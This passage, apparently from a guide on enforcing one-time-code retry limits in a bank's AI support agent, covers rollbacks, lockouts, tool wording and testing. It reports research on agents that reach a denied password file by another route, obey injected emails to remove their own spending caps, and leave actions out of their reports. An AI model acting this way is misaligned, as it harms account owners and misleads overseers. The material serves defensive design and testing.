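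The physical version of this attack worked on the iPhone 5c. In 2016, the FBI wanted to unlock one that had belonged to a terrorist suspect. Experts suggested copying the phone's memory chip, trying some passcodes and restoring the copy. The FBI's director, James Comey, said this didn't work. Skorobogatov then did it with under $100 of parts, as described in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (2016).

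He removed the memory chip, connected it through a plug and made a backup. The phone allowed six tries before it imposed a one-minute wait, so after six tries he switched it off and restored the backup. Each round took about 90 seconds, so trying all four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. He also built a working clone of the chip. With several clones, he could restore one while testing another, which reduced the time to about 20 hours for four digits and three months for six.

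Counting each attempt before checking it wouldn't have stopped this attack, because restoring the old copy also erased the new count. The phone's main processor contained a secret key that nobody could copy, but the failure count was stored on a separate chip that anyone with the right equipment could rewrite. Skorobogatov suggested that the processor and the memory authenticate each other with a fresh challenge each time, so that old data would no longer be accepted as current.

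Customers can't access the bank's database, but the bank's staff can roll it back by accident. If they restore last night's backup, the records of today's failures disappear, and codes that customers have already used become valid again if they haven't expired. After a restore, the bank should cancel all outstanding codes and verified-state records and block number changes through the chat for 24 hours. It can use a separate log of charges to recover the failures missing from the yearly count.

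Backup servers can cause a smaller rollback. Many databases copy each change to a second server a moment later, so if the first server fails, the second may be missing the latest charges. The bank can avoid this by having line 3 wait until both servers have saved the change. The check should also never read the count from a copy that may be out of date.

### Limits held in hardware

Encrypted phone backups need stronger protection because the company that stores the data is a possible attacker. A phone's owner can remember a six-digit PIN but not a long encryption key. If the company could test PINs without a limit, it could quickly try all million and read the backup.

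*SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) reports that the backup systems of Apple, Google and Signal relied on *hardware security modules*, small computers built to resist tampering. The phone encrypts its backup key so that only such a module can decrypt it. The module releases the key to someone who supplies the hash of the correct PIN, and it limits attempts on each account. Unlike in the iPhone 5c, the same protected device therefore checks the PIN and enforces the limit.

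The messaging app Signal limited PIN guesses using an *enclave*, a protected area of an ordinary server processor. *A few thoughts about Signal's Secure Value Recovery* (2020) explains that the enclave stores a random 256-bit secret and a hash of the PIN for each user, and releases the secret only if the hash matches. The enclave doesn't save this data permanently to disk, which helps protect the retry limit because an operator who could save and reload the data might restore an earlier count. Later versions keep the number of guesses in the memory of several servers, which have to agree on it. The newest version also splits the secret across three types of enclave from different cloud providers, so a flaw in one type isn't enough to get past the limit.

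Dauterman and colleagues wanted a limit that survives the theft of some of the modules. Their SafetyPin design splits the backup key among 40 modules out of a few thousand, and the PIN determines which 40. A recovery works like this:

1. The phone asks the service to record the attempt in a log that the modules help to maintain. Nobody is supposed to be able to remove an entry.
2. Each module keeps a short digest of the latest log, which lets it check whether an entry is really there.
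3. The phone sends its part of the encrypted key to each chosen module, with proof that the log contains the attempt.
4. The modules check the proof before they unlock anything. Afterwards, they give up their ability to unlock that backup again.

Like the charge in line 3, the log entry records the attempt before any module helps. Outside organisations can also watch the log and warn the owner about a recovery. To succeed without the PIN, an attacker would have to take over more than about 6% of the modules. In tests with 100 cheap modules, a recovery took about a second. A service handling a billion recoveries a year would need about 3,100 modules, 50 to 100 times as many as standard systems use.

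| Where the count is | What can take it back | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved conversation | Editing a message, or restoring or copying the chat | Any customer |
| Memory chip of the iPhone 5c | Writing back an earlier copy | Someone with the phone and cheap parts |
| The bank's database | Restoring a backup | The bank's staff |
| SafetyPin's modules and log | Taking over a large share of the modules | An attacker with access to several data centres |

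The bank doesn't need special hardware for texted codes. Its administrators could already change a phone number directly, so hiding the counter from them would protect little. Hardware makes more sense for a PIN that rarely changes, because without it, an insider who copied the PIN database could test every value on another computer, where no retry limit applies.

### When the counter's database is down

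The bank also has to decide whether check_code refuses the action (*fails closed*) or allows it (*fails open*) when it can't reach the counter.

Reddy and colleagues made the gates in their airline experiment fail open. If a gate had an error, the software recorded it and let the call through, so that a bug wouldn't block legitimate bookings. This made sense for an added check whose failure returned the agent to its previous state. Failing open is much riskier for a retry limit, because a stranger can make thousands of guesses during one outage.

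If the service fails open for an hour, a stranger using 1,000 conversations has a 6% chance of getting into an account, the same as when servers combine their counts only once an hour. The stranger may be able to cause the outage by flooding the database with requests. Failing closed does much less harm. With 100,000 number changes a year, an hour's outage would delay about 11 customers, who could try again later or visit a branch.

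Other actions can justify proceeding without a working counter. If a customer reports a stolen card, a delay may let the thief spend money. Freezing the card for the wrong person is a nuisance, but the bank can reverse the freeze. The agent could therefore freeze a card when the counter is down, but it should still refuse to unfreeze one.

Some systems fail open by accident. A developer may write a general instruction to continue after any error, including errors in the retry limit. Other systems keep the count in a *cache*, a fast temporary store that may delete old entries when it is full. If the program treats a missing entry as zero failures, the stranger gets a new allowance and no error appears. The pseudocode refuses the attempt when the row is missing, because line 3 finds nothing to change, so the bank has to create the row when it opens the account.

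Keeping the codes and the counts in the same database is safest. When that database is down, the service can read neither the count nor the real code, so it can't check a guess. The tool should then report that the check is unavailable rather than "no match", so that the model doesn't tell customers their codes are wrong.

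## What happens when the limit is reached

After a third wrong code, the bank's retry counter blocks every further code, including the right one. The bank still has to decide how long the lockout lasts, what else it blocks, what the agent may say about it and who can lift it. A strict lockout keeps a thief out, but it also lets a stranger shut out the account's owner by entering wrong codes on purpose.

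### Delays, temporary locks and disabled codes

The mildest response is a *growing delay*, a wait that gets longer after each failure. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) list it as an optional measure, with waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account nears its limit. If each wait is twice as long as the one before, the first seven add up to about an hour, and every later one lasts an hour. A delay alone doesn't stop the guessing, because a stranger can still make one guess an hour, or 8,760 a year, which gives a 0.9% chance of finding a six-digit code.

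The delay must also apply to the whole account, because a stranger with many chats open can keep trying in one chat while waiting for a reply in another. The bank can store the time of the next permitted try in the account's row and check it in the same database step as the two limits.

A temporary lockout blocks every attempt for a fixed period. The University of Idaho, for example, locks some accounts after three failures at the second login step and unlocks them 15 minutes later. The failure count resets after five minutes, so someone who waits that long after every two failures might never trigger the lock.

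Disabling the login method is the harshest response. NIST requires it after at most 100 failures in a row. If someone has been guessing at two methods together, such as a password and a security key, the company must disable both.

| Response | What a stranger can still do | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Growing delay, up to an hour | Make one guess an hour | A correct code |
| 24-hour lockout after three failures | Make three guesses a day | Time |
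| Disabling texted codes | Nothing with that method | A new registration or identity check |

The bank's daily and yearly limits combine the last two rows. Adding a 30-second wait before the third try would help, because it gives a late text message time to arrive.

Codes that arrive during a lockout shouldn't make it longer. They don't change the bank's counter, so the lock ends on schedule. If each refused code restarted the 24 hours, a stranger could keep an account locked forever with one message a day, and a model that repeats refused calls could do the same by accident.

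### Locking out somebody else

In a chat open to everyone, a stranger who knows a customer's email address can enter three wrong codes in about a minute. The customer then can't change a phone number through the chat that day. After ten days of this, the yearly limit is reached and the customer has to visit a branch. This is a *denial-of-service attack*, which blocks people from a service without breaking into it. OWASP's older checklist lists account lockout attacks as a threat alongside password guessing.

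ARIN, the registry that manages internet addresses in North America, used to lock accounts after five failed logins. *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16* (2020) records an anonymous user's complaint that this was "a fairly trivial denial of service attack" waiting to happen to ARIN's customers. Within eight months ARIN had introduced puzzles and increasingly long waits, while keeping a limit on failed logins for each account. Its staff now contact affected customers when they think it necessary.

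If all channels share one count of wrong codes, a stranger who enters three in the chat also blocks the owner on the telephone. Separate counts would keep the telephone working, but they would give the stranger a new set of attempts in each channel. The bank can avoid this tradeoff by keeping one count across all channels and turning off only texted codes for number changes when the limit is reached. The owner can still ask about a payment by phone, or change the number with another proof, such as a fingerprint in the bank's app.

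Another remedy is to reserve some of the guesses for the owner. Smart lockout, a feature of Microsoft's login service, keeps separate counters for familiar and unfamiliar locations, so a stranger's failures elsewhere don't use up the owner's tries at home. The bank could similarly split its yearly limit of 30 guesses into 20 for unknown devices and 10 for known ones. A stranger who used up the 20 would still leave the owner 10. Even if the stranger's device passed for a known one, the total would still be 30, so the risk to the account would be no higher than before.

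The reserve doesn't cover every genuine user. Microsoft warns that smart lockout can't guarantee that a genuine user is never locked out. People who change their phone number have often just bought a new phone, which the bank doesn't recognise. Callers would also have to share the allowance for unknown devices unless they start the call from inside the app.

NIST's other optional measures are a puzzle before each attempt and a check for unusual locations, timing or browsers. The puzzle now adds little protection. In *I-HITL*, a study of AI agents by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), the agent encountered a puzzle in 23 of 500 runs on Amazon's website. The researchers stopped those runs to respect Amazon's terms, but expected that the agent could have solved every puzzle.

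Accepting codes only from customers who have logged in to the app does much more to stop strangers from locking customers out, because a stranger would need the customer's password to use up even one try. Customers who have forgotten their password would have to recover the login first, but this inconvenience is much rarer than a lock that anyone can trigger.

A company's login provider may not lock users out when they reach a retry limit. paila (2026), a developer who had built a custom step for emailed codes on Microsoft's Azure AD B2C, asked whether the platform would lock out people who kept entering wrong codes. A Microsoft moderator replied that the platform's smart lockout applies only to sign-in with a username and password.

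### Voice agents that mishear digits

Some support agents take codes over the telephone, where speech recognition adds errors. If it gets one digit in 50 wrong and the errors are independent, it transcribes a six-digit code correctly 88.6% of the time (0.98^6), and about 0.15% of callers fail three times in a row despite reading the code out perfectly. If it gets one digit in 20 wrong, that share rises to 1.9%. In practice, though, the software will often mishear the same caller again because of a bad line or an accent it handles poorly, so the lockouts will fall mainly on those callers.

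The bank shouldn't raise the limit for voice calls, because a stranger could then call to get extra guesses. Instead, it can have callers type the code on the phone's keypad and send the digits straight to check_code, bypassing the speech recognition and the model. For callers who can't use a keypad, the agent can read the digits back and ask the caller to confirm them before it submits them. Reading them back doesn't use up a try, because the service hasn't checked the code yet. If the agent can't tell whether the caller said five or nine, it should ask, since submitting both versions uses two tries.

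Recognising the caller's voice is no substitute for the code. NIST forbids comparing voices as a biometric check.

### Codes and conversations on demand

A stranger can also cost the bank money without guessing anything. The budget of five codes a day protects each customer from a flood of texts, but someone with a list of a million customers could still request five million texts a day, which would cost $50,000 a day at one US cent per text. The bank normally sends about 300 codes a day, so a ceiling of 3,000 for the whole service would hold the bill to $30 a day. Above the ceiling, the bank could send codes only to customers who have logged in. The software should also stop texting an account that has reached its limit, because the owner couldn't use the code.

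Long conversations are expensive for a different reason. Because the software sends back the whole conversation at every step, the model's provider charges for the old text each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, express the total input as a formula. If the first request contains *P* tokens, the short pieces of text in which providers bill, and each tool result adds *T* more, then *N* calls to the model process

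*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

With *P* = 3,000 and *T* = 500, ten calls process 52,500 tokens and a hundred calls process 2,775,000, about 53 times as many.

The experiments covered attackers who control what a tool returns, for example a document service that answers each request with padding and an invitation to fetch the next page. The most expensive session cost $3.40 at list prices, while no ordinary session cost more than 2.5 cents. A customer who keeps a chat going with long messages could produce similar growth, but the experiments didn't test that.

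Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks and stopped all of them by having the agent's software limit the size and growth of requests, the number of repeated calls and total spending. Of 95 public tool servers and related projects that they audited in full, only 17 had any of these kinds of safeguard, and only one capped the cost.

Shortening the history also saves money, but compressing old results works better than deleting them. On 12 tasks that depended on those results, agents succeeded in 10 or 11 when the software compressed them and in only 2 when it deleted them. The bank can compress a chat or end an overlong one without giving anyone new tries, because the count of failures isn't in the transcript.

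### What the tool tells the model

The model reads the result of check_code before it chooses its next step, so the wording affects whether it calls the tool again. "Verification failed, please try again" encourages another call. A final refusal should state that no further call can succeed and what the agent can offer instead. In the study by Sankar and colleagues described earlier, refusals that included the broken rule and a hint led to far fewer repeated calls than a bare notice that the call hadn't run.

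| Result | Text for the model | Tries used |
|---|---|---|
| Bad format | The code must have six digits. Ask the customer to enter it again. | None |
| No match | Wrong code. Ask the customer to read the newest message. Don't call again without new digits. | One |
| No tries left | Final. Codes can't be used for this change today. Offer a branch appointment. | None |
| Check unavailable | The service is down. Don't tell the customer that the code was wrong. | None |

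A well-worded refusal reduces repeated attempts, but the limit can't depend on wording. In another test by Breckenridge and colleagues, a coding agent's settings denied it access to a file of passwords, and its task contained a planted request for the file's contents. In one published run, the software refused the agent's first attempt and a second one made with a different tool, but the agent then reached the file by a third route that the settings didn't cover. Each refusal applied to only one route, and the agent responded by looking for another. A refusal should therefore name the action that is no longer allowed (for example, "this number can't be changed today"), and every route to that action must pass the same check.

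The result can safely show customers who have logged in how many tries remain and when the lock ends. If the reader has not logged in, an honest customer who knows that one try is left will look at the message more carefully, but a stranger learns how many guesses remain and, if a new chat starts with two tries left, that somebody else has failed today. This helps the stranger only a little, since the limit still holds.

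In a chat open to everyone, the number could also reveal which accounts exist. The bank must either keep a matching count for unknown identifiers, as described earlier, or leave the number out. It should keep details such as the time of the failures out of the tool's result and text them to the phone on file, which the stranger doesn't have.

The software sends the model a list of available tools with every request, so after a lockout it can also leave out send_code, check_code and change_phone and add a tool that books a branch appointment. This makes the model less likely to promise another try, and the chat costs less because the model makes fewer useless calls. The model may still call check_code, since earlier calls remain in the transcript, and other chats may still list the tool. The software must therefore reject calls to tools that aren't on the list, and the checking service must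 keep refusing codes for that account.

### Powers the agent must not have

Giving the bank's agent a fourth tool, reset_tries, for customers with a good reason would turn the enforced limit back into an instructed one. The model would decide which reasons are good, and the stranger with the story about the supervisor could ask it for a reset. An optional field in check_code that raises the limit has the same flaw, as does a general database tool that can edit the table of failures.

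An agent can gain the ability to raise its own limit without anyone intending it, if the approval for a higher limit arrives somewhere the agent can read. Breckenridge and colleagues, from Cornell Tech and Yale, tested this with wallets from the payments company Circle, which let an agent spend cryptocurrency up to a daily cap. Removing the cap requires a one-time code that Circle emails to the owner. The researchers gave an agent a wallet with a $10 cap and access to the owner's email, and asked it only to summarise new messages. Some came from an attacker who wanted the cap removed.

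The researchers ran ten small and medium-sized models, released between April and July 2026, 50 times each. The instructions told every agent to treat email as data and never as commands. Seven models still removed their own cap at least once by fetching the code from the inbox and entering it. The Claude models never did. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) gave the figure as nine of ten, citing a post by the research group, but the paper reports seven. These runs measured only whether the agents removed the cap. In one complete run, the agent also sent $1,000 to the attacker's address.

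No retry limit would have helped, because the agent entered the right code on its first try. The code was supposed to confirm that the owner approved, but anyone who could read the owner's email could enter it.

Breckenridge and colleagues told Circle about the results on 22 September 2026, and Circle acknowledged the report. In its setup guide, Circle now warns users never to give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email and tells them to enter the code themselves. The researchers call this sensible but point out that the approval step hasn't changed, so it is up to users to keep the agent out of the inbox. An agent that reached the inbox another way, such as through a browser that is already logged in, could still approve its own request.

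The researchers recommend sending the approval to a device outside the agent's control. They consider a texted or emailed code insufficient if an agent might be able to read it. The handheld card readers that some banks issue are enough for honest customers, because the customer types the payment details into the reader and the key never reaches the computer. The researchers also built a phone app that displays the exact request and approves it only after a fingerprint or face check.

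The bank's own agent can't read customers' texts, but a customer's personal AI assistant might be able to. A bank that expects customers to use such assistants could ask for approval in its app instead of texting a code.

Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, found that a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the same machine. The two results are compatible if this finding applies only when the machine can still be trusted, because Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the agent may control the whole machine.

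Requests for a person to approve each increase also need a limit. Pollishetty and Cargill could measure this on seven agent platforms, and none limited the number of approval requests within a run. Their own design ties each approval to one exact action, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. NIST has seen the same problem with login requests, which some people approve just to stop the interruptions. It recommends capping the number of notifications sent since the last successful login. The bank could stop asking after two refusals.

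### Choosing where the code goes

A one-time code doesn't verify identity if the person requesting it can choose where it is sent. The Hacker News' *An AI Agent Found a Critical OTP Bypass in Production* (2026) describes an authorised test in which an agent from the security firm Reflectiz found this flaw on the live website of a major insurer with millions of users. The login normally texted a code to the phone on file, but the request also contained the delivery method and the address, and the server accepted both without checking that the address belonged to the account. The agent had a code sent to its own inbox and logged in, at which point its safeguards stopped the test. A real attacker would also have needed some of the customer's identifying details.

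Reflectiz reported the flaw to the insurer, sponsored the article, and promoted the finding in a webinar. The webinar, *Two Ethical Hackers Built a Pentest Agent. Here’s What It Found* (2026), describes the company only as a major international insurer. Because the insurer is unnamed, outsiders can't compare the account with the insurer's own version. The mistake is plausible, since Meta's faulty code also sent reset links to addresses that had never belonged to the accounts.

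The bank's send_code must therefore have no field for a delivery address. The software reads the old number from the customer database and uses the new number supplied by the model only in the text of the message. If customers can choose between two registered phones, the model can pass "first" or "second", and the software looks up the number.

### Who can restore access

A lockout sends people to the recovery process, so a thief may trigger one on purpose if recovery is easier to pass than the original check. The evidence for restoring access has to be at least as strong as the method it restores. NIST also applies this rule to the retry count, which a logged-in user can reset only for methods no stronger than that login, so a password alone can't restore a stronger method.

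Self-service recovery is convenient but can undo the limit. According to Microsoft, a locked-out user can start a password reset without help. If the bank offered a similar reset and confirmed it with another texted code, wrong codes entered there would have to add to the same count. Otherwise each lockout would allow a new set of guesses. OWASP suggests treating recent attempts to unlock an account as a warning sign.

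| Who | What they may do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Explain the lock and book an appointment | None needed |
| The customer, in the app | Change the number without a texted code | A login and a fingerprint |
| Telephone staff | Book an appointment, or call back on the number on file | None needed |
| Branch staff | Clear the yearly count and approve a new number | A passport or similar document, recorded in the system |

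Recovery codes can spare some customers the trip, such as those who have lost their phones. The customer receives these single-use codes in advance and keeps them on paper. Entering a wrong code has to count as a failure like any other.

A working phone number isn't always good evidence either. A thief can sometimes persuade a phone company to move a customer's number to another SIM card, and the texted codes then go to the thief. NIST advises companies to consider signs of such a change before they text a code. If the number moved to a new SIM card yesterday, the bank should ask for another proof, even if the account has no failures.

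### Handing the case to a person

Human staff can also be persuaded to skip a check. In July 2025, the consumer goods company Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack that Clorox said cost it about $380 million. Clorox alleged that help-desk workers had given a caller new passwords without verifying the caller's identity, even though Clorox had supplied written procedures for such requests. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had performed reasonably, and not to manage cybersecurity. If the allegation is right, the written procedure failed in the same way as a limit in a model's instructions, because the workers could reset a password without following it.

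The bank's staff software should therefore enforce the same rules as the agent's. The button that clears the yearly count stays inactive until a branch has recorded a document check, and telephone staff don't have the button. A clerk who believes a caller's story can then be sympathetic and book an appointment, but can't allow another try.

The clerk also needs to know what happened before the hand-over. Many agents write a summary of the conversation for this purpose. The summary helps explain what the customer wants, but it is poor evidence of what happened at the check, because a stranger who can persuade the model to allow another try can also persuade it to write that the customer passed.

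Agents have left important facts out of their reports. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, describes a research agent at OpenAI that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and omitted the spending from its report. In a published run from the spending-cap study, the agent reported removing the cap but left the confirmation code out of its summary because the attacker's email had asked it to.

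The clerk's screen should take the history from the checking service's log, which lists the number of failures today and this year, the channel and time of each, the number of codes sent, and whether the account is locked. The model's summary can appear below, labelled as written by the agent from what the customer said. If the summary includes only one mistyped code but the log contains three failures from three different chats, the clerk has a good reason to ask for a passport.

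## Testing that the limit holds

The decisive test of the bank's retry limit replaces the model with a short script that calls every tool the agent has, as often as it can and with any arguments the tools accept. The script represents the worst case, a model that agrees to whatever a stranger asks. If the limit holds, it doesn't depend on the model, so neither a new model version nor a stranger with a more convincing story can break it. If the limit fails, somebody has to change the software, because rewording the model's instructions can't fix it.

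For the bank, the test could run like this:

1. The tester opens a test account and registers a phone that the tester holds, which makes it possible to read the real code.
2. The script calls send_code, then submits three wrong codes to check_code.
3. The script submits the right code.
4. The script calls change_phone and every other tool, adding fields that the tools shouldn't have, such as an account number or a higher limit.

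The bank passes if check_code refuses the right code and the old phone number is still in the customer database. Submitting a fourth wrong code instead would prove much less, because a service with no limit would refuse it too. OWASP's testing guide uses the same method on login pages, where the tester enters several wrong passwords and then the correct one. It advises anyone with only one test account to leave this test until last, since a working lockout will lock that account.

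The guide's example tries three wrong passwords and then the right one, and repeats this with one more wrong password each time until the account locks. Each success may reset the count, so this finds the limit on consecutive failures but not a yearly limit. To test the bank's yearly limit of 30 failures, the script can repeat rounds of two wrong codes and one right one, and move the test system's clock forward whenever the script runs out of codes for the day. The thirtieth failure comes just before the right code in the fifteenth round, so the service must refuse that code.

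The script should run twice, first in the model's place inside the agent, with the bank's hooks and gateway switched on, and then sending its requests straight to the checking service. If only the first run passes, the limit is in the hooks or the gateway, and the website and the phone line may have no limit.

Both runs need to use the bank's actual configuration, because a product's controls may not be switched on. For example, Microsoft's *OWASP LLM Top10 Mapping*, which compares a toolkit for controlling agents with OWASP's list of risks, lists a prompt injection scanner that developers have to turn on themselves.

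### Seven more tests, in order

The remaining tests use the same script and test account. The order matters because a fault in the first two tests would make the later counts hard to interpret.

| Test | What the script does | The bank passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other spellings | Enters three wrong codes, writing the email address or phone number differently each time | The service refuses the right code under every spelling |
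| 2. New conversations and channels | Enters one wrong code each by chat, phone and website, then the right one in a new chat | The service refuses the right code |
| 3. Simultaneous calls | Sends 50 different wrong codes at once | The service compares only three of them |
| 4. Restored sessions | Edits an earlier message, copies the chat, and restarts the agent and the checking service | The count stays the same |
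| 5. Failed databases and time-outs | Stops the counter's database, then drops replies and re-sends requests | No code succeeds without a working counter, and one guess delivered ten times counts once |
| 6. Repeated requests for codes | Asks for a new code after each wrong guess, then for a sixth code | The fourth guess fails even if it is right, and no sixth code goes out |
| 7. Other routes | Tries to change the number through every program that can write to it | No number changes without a verified-state record |

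The third test can pass by luck. Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*, describes a small service for one-time codes that should stop accepting guesses after five. When 50 guesses arrived together, 47 got through. A *race detector*, a tool that watches a running program for unprotected access to shared data, found eight faults, all in the function that records failures. Yardeni then replaced the data structure with one designed for simultaneous use. The detector found nothing and the test passed, but the function still read the count, checked it and wrote it back in separate steps, so two guesses could read the same count and both get past the limit. Yardeni fixed this by putting a lock around all the steps.

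A flawed program could pass the test by luck, so the tester can add a one-second pause between the counter's steps in a test copy. The pause gives a flawed program time to read the old count for all 50 guesses. It doesn't affect the bank's counter, which has no gap between those steps. The tester should also count the comparisons in the service's log, since the replies alone may not show how many codes the service compared.

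Yardeni's example deliberately leaves two of the other faults unfixed: a restart wipes the counts, and guesses can be spread over several copies of the service. It lists both as risks that a business might accept. The bank can't accept the first, because routine updates restart the service many times a year, and each restart would clear the yearly total.

A counter can also lose its data when it runs out of space. A 2024 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a public collection of software flaws, describes an application whose protection against password guessing relied on a weak cache, so an attacker could bypass the limit by overflowing the cache. As part of the fifth test, the tester can record failures on enough other test accounts to fill the counter's storage, then check that the first account's count hasn't changed. The tester should also stop the checking service after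 each line of the counter's code in turn and confirm that every guess is still counted.

The sixth test detects limits that apply only to each code separately, which a test with a single code would miss. Duende Software's product allows five tries per code and one new code a minute. If those were the only limits, a stranger could make 7,200 guesses a day and would have a 0.7% chance each day of guessing a six-digit code.

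For the seventh test, the tester should list the routes from the database's permissions, because the documentation may omit some. The tester should check password resets with particular care. Several versions of Aviatrix Controller, a network product, set no limit on reset attempts, according to a 2025 advisory listed by GCVE.

### What test conversations can show

A more familiar way to test an agent is to talk to it. Suppose the bank's limit exists only in the model's instructions, and the model refuses in all 300 conversations in which staff try to get a fourth guess. By the earlier calculation, a model that gives way in 1% of conversations would still pass this test about 5% of the time, so passing doesn't fully rule out a 1% failure rate. At that rate, a thief who held 300 conversations would usually get a fourth guess.

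After *n* conversations without a failure, the highest failure rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

The last column of the table gives the thief's chance of success if the true rate is that high.

| Test conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits | Chance of a breach in a thief's 300 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
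| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 90,000 | 0.003% | 1% |

To bring the thief's chance down to 1%, the bank would need about 90,000 conversations without a failure and would have to repeat them for every new model.

Even that assumes that the test conversations resemble the thief's, and a thief looks for a story the testers didn't think of. In the airline experiment by Nakash and colleagues, planned attacks worked much more often than a simulated customer making the same requests. A failed test is much easier to interpret, because if even one tester gets a fourth guess compared, the bank isn't enforcing its limit.

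Conversation tests work well for measuring behaviour where a few failures do little harm. The bank can use them to check whether the model explains the lockout clearly, stops calling check_code after a final refusal, and avoids telling customers their code was wrong when the service was down. It can also measure how often the model uses two tries on one message. If this happens in 1% of chats, a few customers will be inconvenienced, and 300 conversations are enough to find a problem much more common than 1%.

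The same arithmetic applies to tests of software. Yu and colleagues ran 288 attacks against NOMOS on banking tasks, and none succeeded. If these were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, and the runs aren't fully independent because they repeat 144 combinations of task and attack. A better reason for confidence is that three rules cover all nine of the attacks' goals, so an attack that used a new story to pursue one of those goals would meet the same rule. For seven of the goals, the outcome depends only on whether the user named the target.

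### Checking every sequence

An *invariant* is a statement that must stay true whatever happens. The bank's limit can be written as three:

- The service never compares more than three wrong codes for one account within 24 hours without a right one in between.
- The service never compares more than 30 wrong codes for one account within 365 days, unless a branch has checked the customer's identity.
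- Every change of phone number uses up one verified-state record for that account and that number.

None of these mentions the model or the conversation, so nobody has to think of persuasive stories to test them.

*Property-based testing* checks invariants on the real program. A tool generates thousands of random sequences of events, such as wrong codes, right codes, new chats, restarts and jumps in time, and checks the invariants after each event. If an invariant fails, the tool removes events until it has the shortest sequence that still causes the failure. A run of 200 events might shrink to two wrong codes, a request for a new code and two more wrong codes. The developer could then see that the count restarts whenever a new code is issued.

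Random sequences can miss a fault that needs exact timing. A model checker, like the one Hubbers and colleagues used on their card counter, tries every order of steps in a simplified description of the program. Suppose an account has one guess left after two failures, and two more guesses arrive at a program that reads the count, compares the code and writes the new count in separate steps. The six steps can happen in 20 different orders. In two of them, one guess finishes before the other starts and the program refuses the second, but in the other 18 the program checks both. Ordinary guesses arrive seconds apart, so everyday testing covers only the two safe orders. With four guesses there are 369,600 orders, too many to check by hand.

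A model checker would also report a small fault in the bank's own counter. Suppose two wrong codes from a stranger and the right one from the owner arrive together. The service counts all three against the limit, compares the right one first, and clears the recent failures at line 9. This also clears the counts for the two wrong codes, which it hasn't compared yet, so the stranger can make three more guesses that day instead of one. The yearly total still includes all five failures. The extra guesses in the first batch can't succeed, because the owner has already used that code, but the first invariant is false as written. The bank could reword it to cover only guesses at unused codes, or change line 9 to keep the counts for unfinished guesses.

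Neither method can show whether the bank chose the right invariant. If a developer writes "per conversation" instead of "for one account", a model checker may prove that a useless limit is enforced correctly. The description that the checker uses may also differ from the real program, for example in a database setting, so the bank needs the property-based tests and the scripted tests as well.

The automatic checks in NOMOS are narrower and test only whether each rule can work at all. They confirm that the tools in a rule exist, that each tool has the argument the rule reads, and that some available tool can satisfy the rule's condition. They also catch rules that block a tool they depend on, as in the authentication example earlier. Yu and colleagues found such faults in 37% of 79 candidate rules for the airline tasks and 13% of 53 for the retail tasks. Faults remained when a larger model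 wrote the rules. One such rule required authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run, although none of those tools could authenticate anyone.

These checks don't show that a rule means the same as the sentence it came from, so a rule can pass them all and still be wrong in practice. In a telecom test, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but NOMOS turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The checks also examine one rule at a time, so they miss cases where two rules each block the tool that the other requires.

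Yu and colleagues found that mistake by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without rules. The ban would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. The same condition refused none of 44 calls when applied to reconnecting a phone line. The replay is a rough filter, because NOMOS flags a rule for a particular tool only if it refuses at least 90% of such calls, and one rule that refused five of six was not flagged. The bank could replay its own chats to check whether the counter would turn away honest customers, but ordinary chats involve few thieves, so they can't show whether the limit would stop one.

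### Monitoring the limit in use

Once the system is running, the bank can set alarms for violations of its invariants. These should alert someone immediately if the service compares a fourth wrong code within 24 hours or if a number changes without a used record, because neither should ever happen.

Other signals need a normal level for comparison. Under the earlier assumptions, the bank's customers enter about 30 wrong codes and request about 300 codes a day, and about two accounts a week reach the daily limit. The bank could send an alert at 60 wrong codes, 600 requests or five locked accounts in a day, well before the service-wide limit of 300 failures takes effect. It needs all three signals because they catch different attacks. A thief who makes one guess at each account never locks any of them but does raise the service-wide total of wrong codes. Someone who floods customers with texts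 may not enter any codes. The bank should also review any account with 15 failures in a year, halfway to its limit.

Refused calls should be counted separately. OWASP's *2. Input threats* recommends alerts for high rates of refusal and for unusual sequences of actions. It also recommends storing the log where the agent can't change it, with labels that link events across agents and sessions. Without these labels, failures in three different chats look like unrelated, innocent mistakes.

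A rise in failures or refusals can have causes other than an attack. Operators can usually use the log to tell the common causes apart if the service records more than "no match".

| Cause | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| A thief guessing codes | A new value each time, often for accounts with no other recent activity |
| Software that re-sends requests | The same idempotency key many times, while the count rises only once |
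| A formatting bug | "Bad format" results from one channel or software version, starting with an update |
| Late text messages | Wrong values that match the customer's previous code |
| A model that ignores refusals | Repeated calls with no new message from the customer between them |

According to Auth0's *Brute Force Protection Playbook*, trying common passwords on many accounts produces a large number of failed logins, while credential stuffing also produces warnings about leaked passwords. A company that groups all failures together would miss this difference.

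The account's owner can recognise some attacks the bank can't, because only the owner knows whether they asked for a code. The bank should text the phone on file after the third wrong code, and text both the old and new phones after a change of number. In *Brute Force*, a web security handbook, 0xn3va recommends that the notice sent when a limit is exceeded include the device, network address and location, with advice on securing the account. For attempts made through the chat, the notice should use the forwarded details, not those of the bank's server.

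OWASP's *Identification and Authentication Failures* advises companies to log every failure and alert administrators when they detect an attack. The bank can test the alerting too, by running the script against a test account on the live system once a month. The test passes if the person on duty receives the alert and the test phone receives the notice.

### What OWASP requires and leaves open

Whoever approves the bank's system may want to compare it with a recognised standard. OWASP's ASVS checklist, now in version 5.0, has three levels of requirements, with the third the strictest. Several of its requirements closely match the tests above.

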